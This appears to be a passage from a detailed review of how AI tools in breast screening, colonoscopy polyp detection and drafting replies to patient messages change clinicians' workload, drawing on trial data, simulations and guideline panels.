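The safety net used radiologists' time productively. It displayed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some. By contrast, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and only 20 of them had cancer.

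Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. The average was 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so these figures don't show whether AI saved any time. Normal images are probably quicker to read with or without a tag. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the difference as a fall in median reading time from 67 to 39 seconds, but those figures are averages for two kinds of examination, both read with AI.

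Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of not reading the examinations tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This approach would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679 in the AI group, that radiologists found despite the tag. This is only a calculation, and radiologists might read differently if they knew that every remaining examination was suspicious.

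### How the design changes the work

Sossavi and colleagues compared AI second readers, AI triage and AI marks shown to every reader, using 13 studies with about a million examinations. The table shows changes from ordinary screening.

| Use of AI | Initial readings | Arbitrations | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Down 50% in most studies | From 21% fewer to 305% more | 2% fewer | 12% more |
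| Triage | Down 19% to 70% | From 29% fewer to no change, where reported | 2% more | 11% fewer |
| Marks for every reader | No change | No change in the one study that reported it | 31% more | 3% fewer |

Only the fall in recalls with triage is statistically significant. The similar detection rates are less reassuring than they look because most of the studies applied AI to old records, and the researchers in the triage studies chose score cutoffs that would preserve detection.

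The difference in arbitrations arises because an AI second reader's assessment can conflict with the radiologist's. In MASAI, the AI's assessment doesn't count as a reading, and most examinations have only one reader, so there is no disagreement to arbitrate. Examinations that triage software clears by itself can't go to arbitration either.

A screening program can reduce disagreements by setting the AI second reader to flag fewer cases, but it may then find fewer cancers. In one Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, arbitrations rose by 38% with a stricter cutoff, instead of 78%. Detection fell from 5.5 to 5.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 for two human readers.

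Arbitration also affects how much patients benefit from the AI's accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' study, 22 readers arbitrated. Before arbitration, the AI or the radiologist had flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise appear between screenings or at the next one. After arbitration, only about 8 to 9% of these cancers remained flagged. The arbitrators were right to be skeptical overall, since they raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumor's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its warning would have been hard to believe.

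Some programs may want to use AI to choose which mammograms get an extra human review. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, studied 10,889 women in northeast Scotland. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and if they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, other readers checked her mammogram again. These 1,345 extra reviews found 11 more cancers. That is one for every 122 reviews, nearly the rate of ordinary screening, which found one for every 103 women. Of the extra reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less.

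The researchers then simulated removing the second human reader whenever the AI and the first reader agreed that a woman was healthy. Together, the two changes would reduce human readings by 31% if one person did each arbitration, 25% if two did and 19% if three did, so a claim about saved work has to include the number of people who arbitrate.

### An example in reader-hours

Suppose a program screens 10,000 women, each reading takes one minute, and ordinary double reading leads to 400 arbitrations. The total staff time for an arbitration is uncertain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to Warren and colleagues' study, estimates it at about five readings, based on 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 for a reading. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*,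 allow five minutes each for an average of 2.5 radiologists, or 12.5 minutes in all. They chose a high figure to avoid underestimating the work.

In the table's triage row, 8% of examinations get a second reader and arbitrations do not change, roughly as in MASAI. The next two rows use the 142% rise in arbitrations at one of Warren and colleagues' centers and the 305% rise from Sossavi and colleagues' review.

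| | Readings | Arbitrations | Hours at 5 minutes per arbitration | Hours at 12.5 minutes per arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 20,000 | 400 | 367 | 417 |
| AI triage | 10,800 | 400 | 213 | 263 |
| AI second reader, arbitrations up 142% | 10,000 | 968 | 247 | 368 |
| AI second reader, arbitrations up 305% | 10,000 | 1,620 | 302 | 504 |

Triage saves 37% to 42% of the hours. The AI second reader removes slightly more readings but saves only 12% to 33% of the hours if arbitrations rise by 142%. If they rise by 305%, the result ranges from an 18% saving to a 21% increase, and the saving disappears once an arbitration takes as much staff time as about eight readings. Hovda and colleagues' measured times imply a ratio close to this, since they cite an average of 2 minutes 12 seconds for each consensus discussion and 41 seconds for a reading.

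Warren and colleagues report that their AI second reader would save 36% of reading time at one center and 44% at the other, counting each arbitration as five readings. They subtract the time for the extra arbitrations, but they divide by the time spent on initial readings alone, leaving out the arbitrations already taking place. Adding those to the total lowers the savings to 33% and 34%. The second center's figure falls further because it was already arbitrating every recall.

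The example assumes that every reading takes the same time. Under triage, a radiologist may read low-risk images quickly, or may slow down because nobody else will check them. MASAI did not measure reading times. Lång and colleagues estimated that triage saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, but they assumed 50 readings an hour in both groups.

### Nineteen minutes of a radiologist's day

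A large saving in reading time may still be a small part of the working day. Hovda and colleagues studied all 16 breast centers in Norway, which had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions and screened about 247,000 women in 2024. At one minute per reading, double reading took up the time of 6.5 full-time radiologists, or 9% of the centers' radiologist time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, or an average of about 19 minutes of each radiologist's seven-hour day.

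Radiologists spend most of their time on work other than screening, such as examining women who have symptoms. Within screening, reading mammograms accounts for only 42% of their time. Consensus discussions take the equivalent of 2.9 full-time radiologists, and tests on recalled women take 6.2. The AI does neither of these tasks, though it may affect both.

The estimate probably overstates the time AI would save, because it assumes a minute per reading and the measured average was 41 seconds. It also assumes no extra time for arbitration, installing the software or monitoring its performance. Hovda and colleagues think current European screening guidelines and rules on human oversight allow AI to replace at most one reader. Software that cleared low-risk examinations by itself could save more time.

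Centers also vary widely around the national average. Reading took 5% of radiologists' time at one center and 21% at another, so the same software would save about four times as large a share of radiologists' time at the second. Even 3.3 full-time radiologists would be valuable in a country with too few. Jessie Gommers, lead author on MASAI's final results, is quoted in the medical journal AJMC as saying that freeing radiologists for other tasks might shorten patients' waiting times. That seems plausible, but the trial did not measure waiting times.

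Recalls could easily affect radiologists' workload more than readings do. Hovda and colleagues assume that each recalled woman takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. Replacing one reader saves a minute per woman, so one additional recall for every 60 women would cancel the saving. In MASAI, the 83 extra recalls would offset only about a tenth of the time saved on readings, and nearly all of the increase came from women who had cancer. In the Danish simulation with the looser cutoff, recalls rose from 2.7% to 3.4%, enough to cancel about 40% of the saving before counting arbitrations.

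Recalls can also fall. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with routine use of AI in Denmark, recalls fell by about a fifth, from roughly 31 to 25 per 1,000 women, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and reading work fell by a third. At the Norwegian times, the program would save about 11 hours of reading per 1,000 women and another 6 hours from fewer recalls. These results do not come from a randomized trial, so other changes in the program may have contributed.

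## Colonoscopy with automatic polyp alerts

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the patient's bowel while software analyzes the video. The software doesn't take over any of the doctor's work, unlike in breast screening, where it can replace one of two readings because the second radiologist only has to look at an existing X-ray. In randomized trials, automatic alerts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from about 37% to 45%, and inspecting the bowel took about half a minute longer. Most of the added work comes later, when laboratories analyze the extra growths and more patients return for repeat examinations.

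### From an alert to a decision

A colonoscope is a thin, flexible tube with a camera. The doctor pushes it to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while checking the bowel wall for polyps, small growths that sometimes develop into cancer. The detection software runs a neural network on the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. In the trial reported in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024), doctors could also choose to hear a sound with each detection.

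After each alert, the doctor checks whether the spot is a polyp or something else, such as a fold in the bowel wall. If it is a polyp, she usually removes it and sends it to a laboratory, where a pathologist identifies the type. In Maas and colleagues' trial, each removed polyp went to the laboratory in its own container. Doctors could leave a polyp in place only if it was in the rectum, was no larger than 5 millimeters and looked harmless.

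The software in that trial produced a median of two false alerts per examination, most often caused by folds. But the researchers counted a false alert only if the box stayed on the screen for more than three seconds. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* (2026) cites a study with an average of 27.3 alerts per examination, most of them caused by the bowel wall. Different counting rules may explain much of this gap. Brief false alerts take little time to dismiss, but they still draw the doctor's attention.

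### The adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a type of polyp that can develop into bowel cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 37 of 100 patients has a rate of 37%, whether she finds one or five in each of them.

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. It does not measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had an adenoma that she missed. Researchers can estimate how many adenomas doctors miss by examining the same patients twice. In six studies that did this, doctors missed 35% of adenomas without alerts and 16% with them.

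Doctors with higher detection rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so hospitals and researchers watch the rate closely. But gains from software may not bring the same benefit, since software can mark only the polyps that the camera shows. NICE, which advises England's health service, reports its clinical experts' doubts in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). They noted that the evidence linking detection rates to cancer predates AI and probably reflects better technique, which brings more of the bowel wall into view.

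### What the trials found

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports pooled results from 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients. An advanced adenoma is at least 10 millimeters across or has other features that make cancer more likely.

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
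| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with at least one harmless polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Inspection time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

Of the 0.22 extra adenomas per colonoscopy, only about 0.01 were advanced, or roughly one in twenty. Without alerts, nearly one in five of the adenomas doctors found were advanced. This comparison is rough because not every trial reported both numbers, and the increase in advanced adenomas could be due to chance. But it suggests that alerts mostly help doctors find small growths. According to one of NICE's experts, fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimeters become cancer.

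Estimates of the added work vary with the trials researchers include. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, cite pooled analyses in which alerts added 0.15 to 0.57 minutes of inspection and increased the removal of harmless polyps by 11% to 39%. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) points out that an extra nine seconds hardly matters, but removing 39% more harmless polyps means more procedures, laboratory costs and anxiety without preventing any cancer.

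In nearly all of these trials, the doctors knew whether the software was on, and they may have looked harder when it was. That extra effort probably doesn't explain the whole gain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a double-blind Chinese trial in which the detection rate was still higher with the software (34%) than without it (28%).

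Some trials found no clear gain. Maas and colleagues randomly assigned patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and their main analysis covered 497 of them. The detection rate was 38.4% with alerts and 37.7% without, and doctors found an average of 0.66 adenomas per patient in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.8 points lower with alerts to 9.3 points higher, so the eight-point gain in the pooled results remains possible. The researchers had planned the trial assuming a detection rate of 18% without alerts, less than half the rate these doctors achieved.

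Trials disagree on whether alerts help experienced doctors. A German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), also found no benefit among highly experienced doctors who already had high detection rates. But in a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), experts' adenoma detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9%, while the gain among less experienced doctors was not statistically significant. The software may matter too. Maas and colleagues tested Discovery, one of three systems for which NICE found no statistically significant improvement across the available trials.

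### The work that follows

Each additional polyp usually has to be removed and analyzed in a laboratory, though a doctor can sometimes discard a small, harmless-looking one without analysis or leave it in place. Some software also predicts whether a polyp is harmless, which could let doctors do this more often and save laboratory work. NICE considers the evidence for that function too weak for use outside research.

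The number and type of polyps also help determine when a patient should return. In one pooled analysis that Antzoulas and colleagues cite, alerts raised the share of patients who needed more intensive follow-up under American guidelines from 8.4% to 11.3%. Bretthauer and colleagues report a simulation of the longer-term effects in people aged 60 to 69.

| Over 10 years, per 10,000 people | Without alerts | With alerts | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
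|---|---|---|---|
| People needing follow-up | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 to 688 more |
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |

On these estimates, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer that alerts prevent. The extra follow-up is also much more certain than the benefit, because the simulation's results are consistent with alerts preventing no cancers. No randomized trial has shown that alerts reduce cancers or deaths.

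Follow-up probably takes more of doctors' time than the alerts do. The alerts add about half a minute of inspection to each colonoscopy, or about nine hours per 1,000 colonoscopies. The simulation implies that about 64 more people per 1,000 would be in follow-up. If each has one more colonoscopy, lasting 20 minutes as in Maas and colleagues' trial, that adds another 21 hours, not counting preparation or laboratory work. A study that timed only the first examination would miss more than two thirds of the added time.

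Preventing cancer also saves work and money, but estimates of the net effect differ between economic models. Antzoulas and colleagues cite one in which alerts would prevent about 7,200 cancers a year in the United States and save $290 million. Alerts also came out ahead in NICE's model, but the differences were small, and each system had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective. NICE may have underestimated the costs because its model left out some of the additional follow-up.

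### Alerts later in the day

Dismissing a few false alerts takes little time in one examination, but a doctor may do several examinations a day. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of alert fatigue in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. They compared detection rates early and late in each doctor's daily schedule, adjusting for inspection time.

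| | First three procedures | Fourth to seventh procedures |
|---|---|---|
| With alerts (880 colonoscopies) | 49.9% (95% CI 45.5 to 54.3) | 39.9% (33.8 to 46.3) |
| Without alerts (820 colonoscopies) | 39.4% (35.1 to 43.8) | 40.9% (32.9 to 49.5) |

Detection fell over the day only among doctors with alerts, and only to about the level of doctors working without them. Fatigue alone should have lowered detection in both groups. The pattern would fit doctors checking the alert boxes carefully early in the day and ignoring them by the end.

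The evidence is still weak. Detection fell by 10 percentage points with alerts and rose by 1.5 points without them, a difference of 11.5 points. Based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 24 points to slightly below zero, so chance could explain the pattern. There were also so few later procedures that alerts could still have been improving detection by several points.

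Huang and colleagues did a secondary analysis of data from a broader study, which did not randomly assign patients to a time of day. Later patients may have had different reasons for the examination or a less thoroughly cleaned bowel. The doctors may differ too, because only those with long lists reach a sixth procedure.

The published abstract, from a conference poster, also gives no figures for how doctors responded to individual alerts. A fall in detection could mean that they dismissed boxes around real polyps, or that they steered the camera less carefully, so fewer polyps came into view for the software to detect. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomize the order of patients and check the recorded video to see whether doctors dismissed more correct alerts as the day went on.

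### Detection without the software

Doctors who get used to alerts might also become worse at finding polyps without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced alerts in late 2021 and then used them on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the alerts were introduced with 648 done without alerts in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and it was still lower after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

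This would be a large loss of skill in three months for doctors who had practiced for an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the software may become less motivated and focused when it is off. Such a loss of vigilance might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The doctors' workload and the mix of patients may also have changed. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. A randomized trial had found that this system raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the actual rate with alerts was 25.3%. Detection therefore seems to have fallen both with and without alerts, which a change in patients or workload could explain as well as a loss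 of skill.

If doctors do become worse without the software, trials in which they alternate between working with and without it would exaggerate its benefit. In the Polish data, detection with alerts was about three percentage points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but about three points lower than before the software arrived.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with alerts, and measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

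| | Before | With alerts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had alerts. After the alerts were removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were almost the same as before they had them, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the software. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland. But the alerts had never improved their results, so they may not have relied on them. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where a decline might be easiest to see.

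Two other studies suggest that alerts can help doctors learn. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection in three years of records from a single center. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved even without the software, though some of the researchers had helped develop the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with alerts later performed better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors.

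The Polish result is a good reason to monitor unaided detection but not strong evidence that alerts reduce skill. NICE also drew no firm conclusion, because none of the studies it considered could rule out other causes, such as a change in patients.

### How guideline panels weighed the evidence

Panels that used largely the same evidence reached different recommendations.

| Panel | Date | Position on alerts |
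|---|---|---|
| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) | 2025 | No recommendation for or against |
| *BMJ*, a British medical journal | 2025 | Against |
| European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy | March 2025 | Weak recommendation in favor, for screening and follow-up only |
| NICE | March 2026 | Six systems allowed for four years while their makers collect more evidence |

The disagreement is mostly about values. Bretthauer and colleagues report in the European statement that 13 panel members voted for alerts and six against. The majority gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer, while the minority thought the benefit too small to justify the extra follow-up and the removal of harmless polyps. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the *BMJ* panel, whose evidence the Europeans used, recommended against alerts. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*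 cites very low certainty about cancer and deaths, and Healio (2025) quotes the AGA panel on the "close tradeoff" between desirable and undesirable effects.

The European and *BMJ* panels tried to judge what well-informed patients would choose, but the *BMJ* panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about alerts, so both panels had to guess. Asking patients how many extra colonoscopies they would accept for a small reduction in cancer risk would be far cheaper than another large trial and might settle more of the disagreement.

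NICE's permission does not cover people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer, because most trials excluded them. The permission requires the companies to collect data on cancers that appear after colonoscopy, polyp detection by type and size, and changes in patients' follow-up. NICE also wants data on procedure time and doctors' experience of the alerts, which some had called distracting.

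American advice may soon change. AGA said it would update its guideline within one to two years, and that doctors should not feel obliged to use the software in the meantime. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has drafted its own guidance and opened it for public comment until July 5, 2026 (ASGE, 2026). The draft covers randomized trials, evidence from ordinary practice, and how doctors interact with AI.

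## Doctors answering patient messages from AI drafts

A language model that drafts replies to patients' messages does part of the doctor's job, whereas colonoscopy software only adds alerts to a job the doctor still does in full. Yet hospital studies have mostly found that drafts save doctors little or no time, because reading them takes up much of the time saved on writing. Many doctors nevertheless find the work less tiring with drafts.

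### From message to reply

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through portals, secure websites linked to their medical records. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose, so the messages do not seem to have replaced appointments.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical system, which Stanford University's clinics tried in 2023. One OpenAI model sorts each message by topic. Another, GPT-4, drafts a reply using the message, parts of the patient's record and the latest clinic note. The doctor sees the message and the draft together, clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply", then edits or writes the reply and sends it.

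The records software logs the time of each step, which lets researchers split the total in two:

total time = reading time + writing time

Reading time runs from opening the message to clicking a reply button, so it includes reading the draft and deciding whether to use it. Writing time runs from that click to sending the reply, and includes correcting the draft and adding new text. Researchers can't separate these two activities using the logs, and can only estimate the amount of correction by comparing the draft with the reply the doctor sent.

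### An early trial in San Diego

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in the summer of 2023. Fifty-two of the physicians volunteered to try AI drafts. Of these, 25 chosen at random got drafts immediately, and the other 27 got them three weeks later. The remaining 70 physicians worked in the same departments without drafts. The table gives medians, and asterisks mark the periods in which a group had drafts.

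| | Group | Before | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (seconds) | Immediate | 26 | 31* | 31* |
| | Delayed | 25 | 29 | 32* |
| | No drafts | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Writing time (seconds) | Immediate | 70 | 60* | 65* |
| | Delayed | 71 | 64 | 71* |
| | No drafts | 58 | 56 | 60 |
| Reply length (characters) | Immediate | 214 | 304* | 276* |
| | Delayed | 276 | 252 | 287* |
| | No drafts | 210 | 211 | 212 |

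After adjusting for differences between groups and periods, Tai-Seale and colleagues estimated that drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this drop could be due to chance. For a typical volunteer, these changes mean about six more seconds of reading and four fewer seconds of writing.

The researchers had hoped to detect a 20% saving, and the confidence interval for writing time rules out one that large. The rise in reading time may not be entirely due to the drafts, because the delayed group was already reading for four seconds longer before its drafts arrived. The analysis includes every reply, whether or not the physician used a draft, so it estimates the effect of making drafts available. That effect is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but the analysis doesn't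 show how much time a good draft saves.

One example from the trial shows why writing time changed so little. A patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the 103-word draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the first sentence, which was about the knee. She explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that she wanted to examine the elbow first.

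### Keeping the draft or throwing it away

A Dutch study shows how the time doctors spend on a reply depends on what they do with the draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital who sent 919 replies between March and June 2024. The clinicians started with the draft in 58% of cases, but kept a substantial part of it in only 43% of those, even though "substantial" meant a match of just 10% or more between the words of the draft and the reply.

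| Median per reply | Reading | Writing | Total | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds | 34 |
| Started with the draft and kept at least 10% | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds | 54 |
| Started with the draft and kept less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds | 37 |

Clinicians who kept the draft had a median time before acting that was 19 seconds longer, and a median writing time that was 14 seconds shorter, than those who started with a blank reply. Total time did not differ significantly between the two groups, but replies from clinicians who kept the draft were about 60% longer.

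Clinicians who discarded most of the draft spent longer on both reading and writing. They took 14 seconds more in total than those who started with a blank reply, although the researchers describe the totals as similar across the groups. If the drafts caused these differences, a clinician would save 4 seconds by keeping a draft and lose 14 by discarding one. She would have to keep more than about 78% of the drafts she started with to save time overall, but clinicians in the study kept only 43%.

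The drafts may not have caused the differences, because the clinicians chose when to use them. A difficult message can take longer to answer and be more likely to get a useless draft. Clinicians who started with a blank reply may have recognized an easy message and ignored the draft, which would explain why they acted so quickly.

### Where drafts do save time

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a small experiment from India, avoids this problem by assigning the method of writing. Nine eye doctors answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, or telling the model what to change.

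| | Average time per answer | Share of drafts changed | Average time when the doctor changed the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | | |
| Editing the draft | 28 seconds | 24% | 50 seconds |
| Telling the model what to change | 46 seconds | 35% | 85 seconds |

Using AI drafts nearly halved the doctors' average time per answer, but only because they left three quarters of the drafts unchanged. When they edited a draft, they took as long as they would have taken to write the answer themselves. The averages imply that an unchanged draft took about 21 seconds.

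Doctors can rarely do so little when answering real messages. The experiment used general questions, such as whether to rest after surgery, and the doctors had no patient records to consider. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of four kinds of American clinic in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

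The time saved also depends on who is answering. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports that, among 323 staff in 13 specialties, using a draft saved support staff 23 seconds per message but saved clinicians only 3. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) found a similar divide at a Colorado health system, where 11 of 12 nurses said they could reply faster with drafts, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that the senior clinicians get the complex messages, which are harder for the model to answer.

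Nine of the 12 nurses also said they could handle more messages without forwarding them. Drafts may therefore reduce doctors' workload by moving some of it to nurses. A study that measured only doctors' time per reply would not detect this shift.

Unused drafts add work as well. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, studied 75 health professionals in New York. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. If staff answered 20 of 100 messages and used drafts for four, they would save 24 seconds per draft used, or 96 seconds in total. Spending one second looking at each of the 96 unused drafts would cancel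 that saving.

### Why the work can feel lighter

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. In the Stanford trial, the clearest case, replies took an average of 11.8 seconds longer once drafts were available. Given the variation among clinicians, the true effect could range from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds lost, so the difference could be due to chance. But the clinicians' rating of their task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 0–100 scale, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a 0–4 scale.

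Both results can be right, because a minute of editing may take less mental effort than a minute of writing. One of the Indian doctors said that when writing from scratch she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" A draft gives her a list to check. It also supplies the polite opening and sympathetic phrases that a tired doctor might struggle to write. In another survey that Hu and colleagues review, 72% of clinicians believed that drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41% believed the same of time in the inbox.

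The Indian experiment shows that less demanding work can take longer. The doctors rated telling the model what to change as the least mentally and physically demanding method, but it was slower than editing the draft directly. When they did ask for changes, they took much longer than when they wrote from scratch.

Still, the drafts probably did not cause the whole fall in task load at Stanford. Clinicians there used an average of only 8.6 drafts each in five weeks, which seems too few to make working with electronic records so much less demanding. The trial had no comparison group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The clinicians' belief that drafts saved time barely changed during the trial, even though the logs showed no saving. Their answers about effort are harder to check because no log records effort.

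AI note-taking has produced a similar gap, both in the emergency departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied and elsewhere. A larger study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI note-taking with 6,770 who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that AI note-taking saved 16 minutes of documentation a day, about 10%, but did not significantly change the time clinicians spent on records outside working hours. The researchers think this saving is too small to fully explain the lower burnout found in earlier studies.

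Newer summaries of note-taking studies also report mixed results. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that two AI tools improved some measures of burnout but made clinically significant mistakes. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes modest time savings but longer notes, which may shift some of the work to the next clinician who reads them.

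### Good replies and the errors left in them

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and concluded that AI drafts were empathetic and about as good as replies by human experts, though their quality was inconsistent. In the Indian experiment, other doctors who didn't know how the answers had been produced judged those based on drafts to be more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. Ratings of harmful were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch and 7 for edited drafts. Answers written from scratch often left out useful information because they averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 for edited drafts.

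A draft can also contain serious errors. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Doctors would have to catch these before sending them, but the experience in India suggests that they let some errors through. One surgeon left in advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, although he normally told them to wait two, saying the draft was "not completely wrong". This is a mild form of automation bias, and the time saving in that experiment came from the same habit of leaving drafts unchanged.

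Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong statement. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft would have prompted that question, so the physician had to think through the case herself. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, makes the same point about omissions in draft notes and reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

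Software could do some of the checking, but it would have to be reliable enough for doctors to read the drafts less carefully. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) tested a system that looks for 59 kinds of error and compares each draft with past replies to similar messages. The system agreed with human reviewers only 50% of the time. A doctor using it would still have to check the draft and would also have to assess the system's warnings.

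### Have newer models changed the result?

The hospital trials from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now old, and newer models should write better drafts. But recent studies have mostly measured how good the drafts are or how much editing they need, so these studies can't show whether doctors now save time.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts with replies by clinicians. They tested six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calculated two shares. Precision, *P*, is the share of the draft that a clinician could keep, and recall, *R*, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They combined these into a score:

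*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If adding and deleting text take equal effort, the score estimates how much editing work the draft saves. On one set of real messages, three small models that hospitals can run themselves averaged 7% precision, 26% recall and a score of 0.10. Training them on examples of good replies raised the score to 0.14. The models in the study were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

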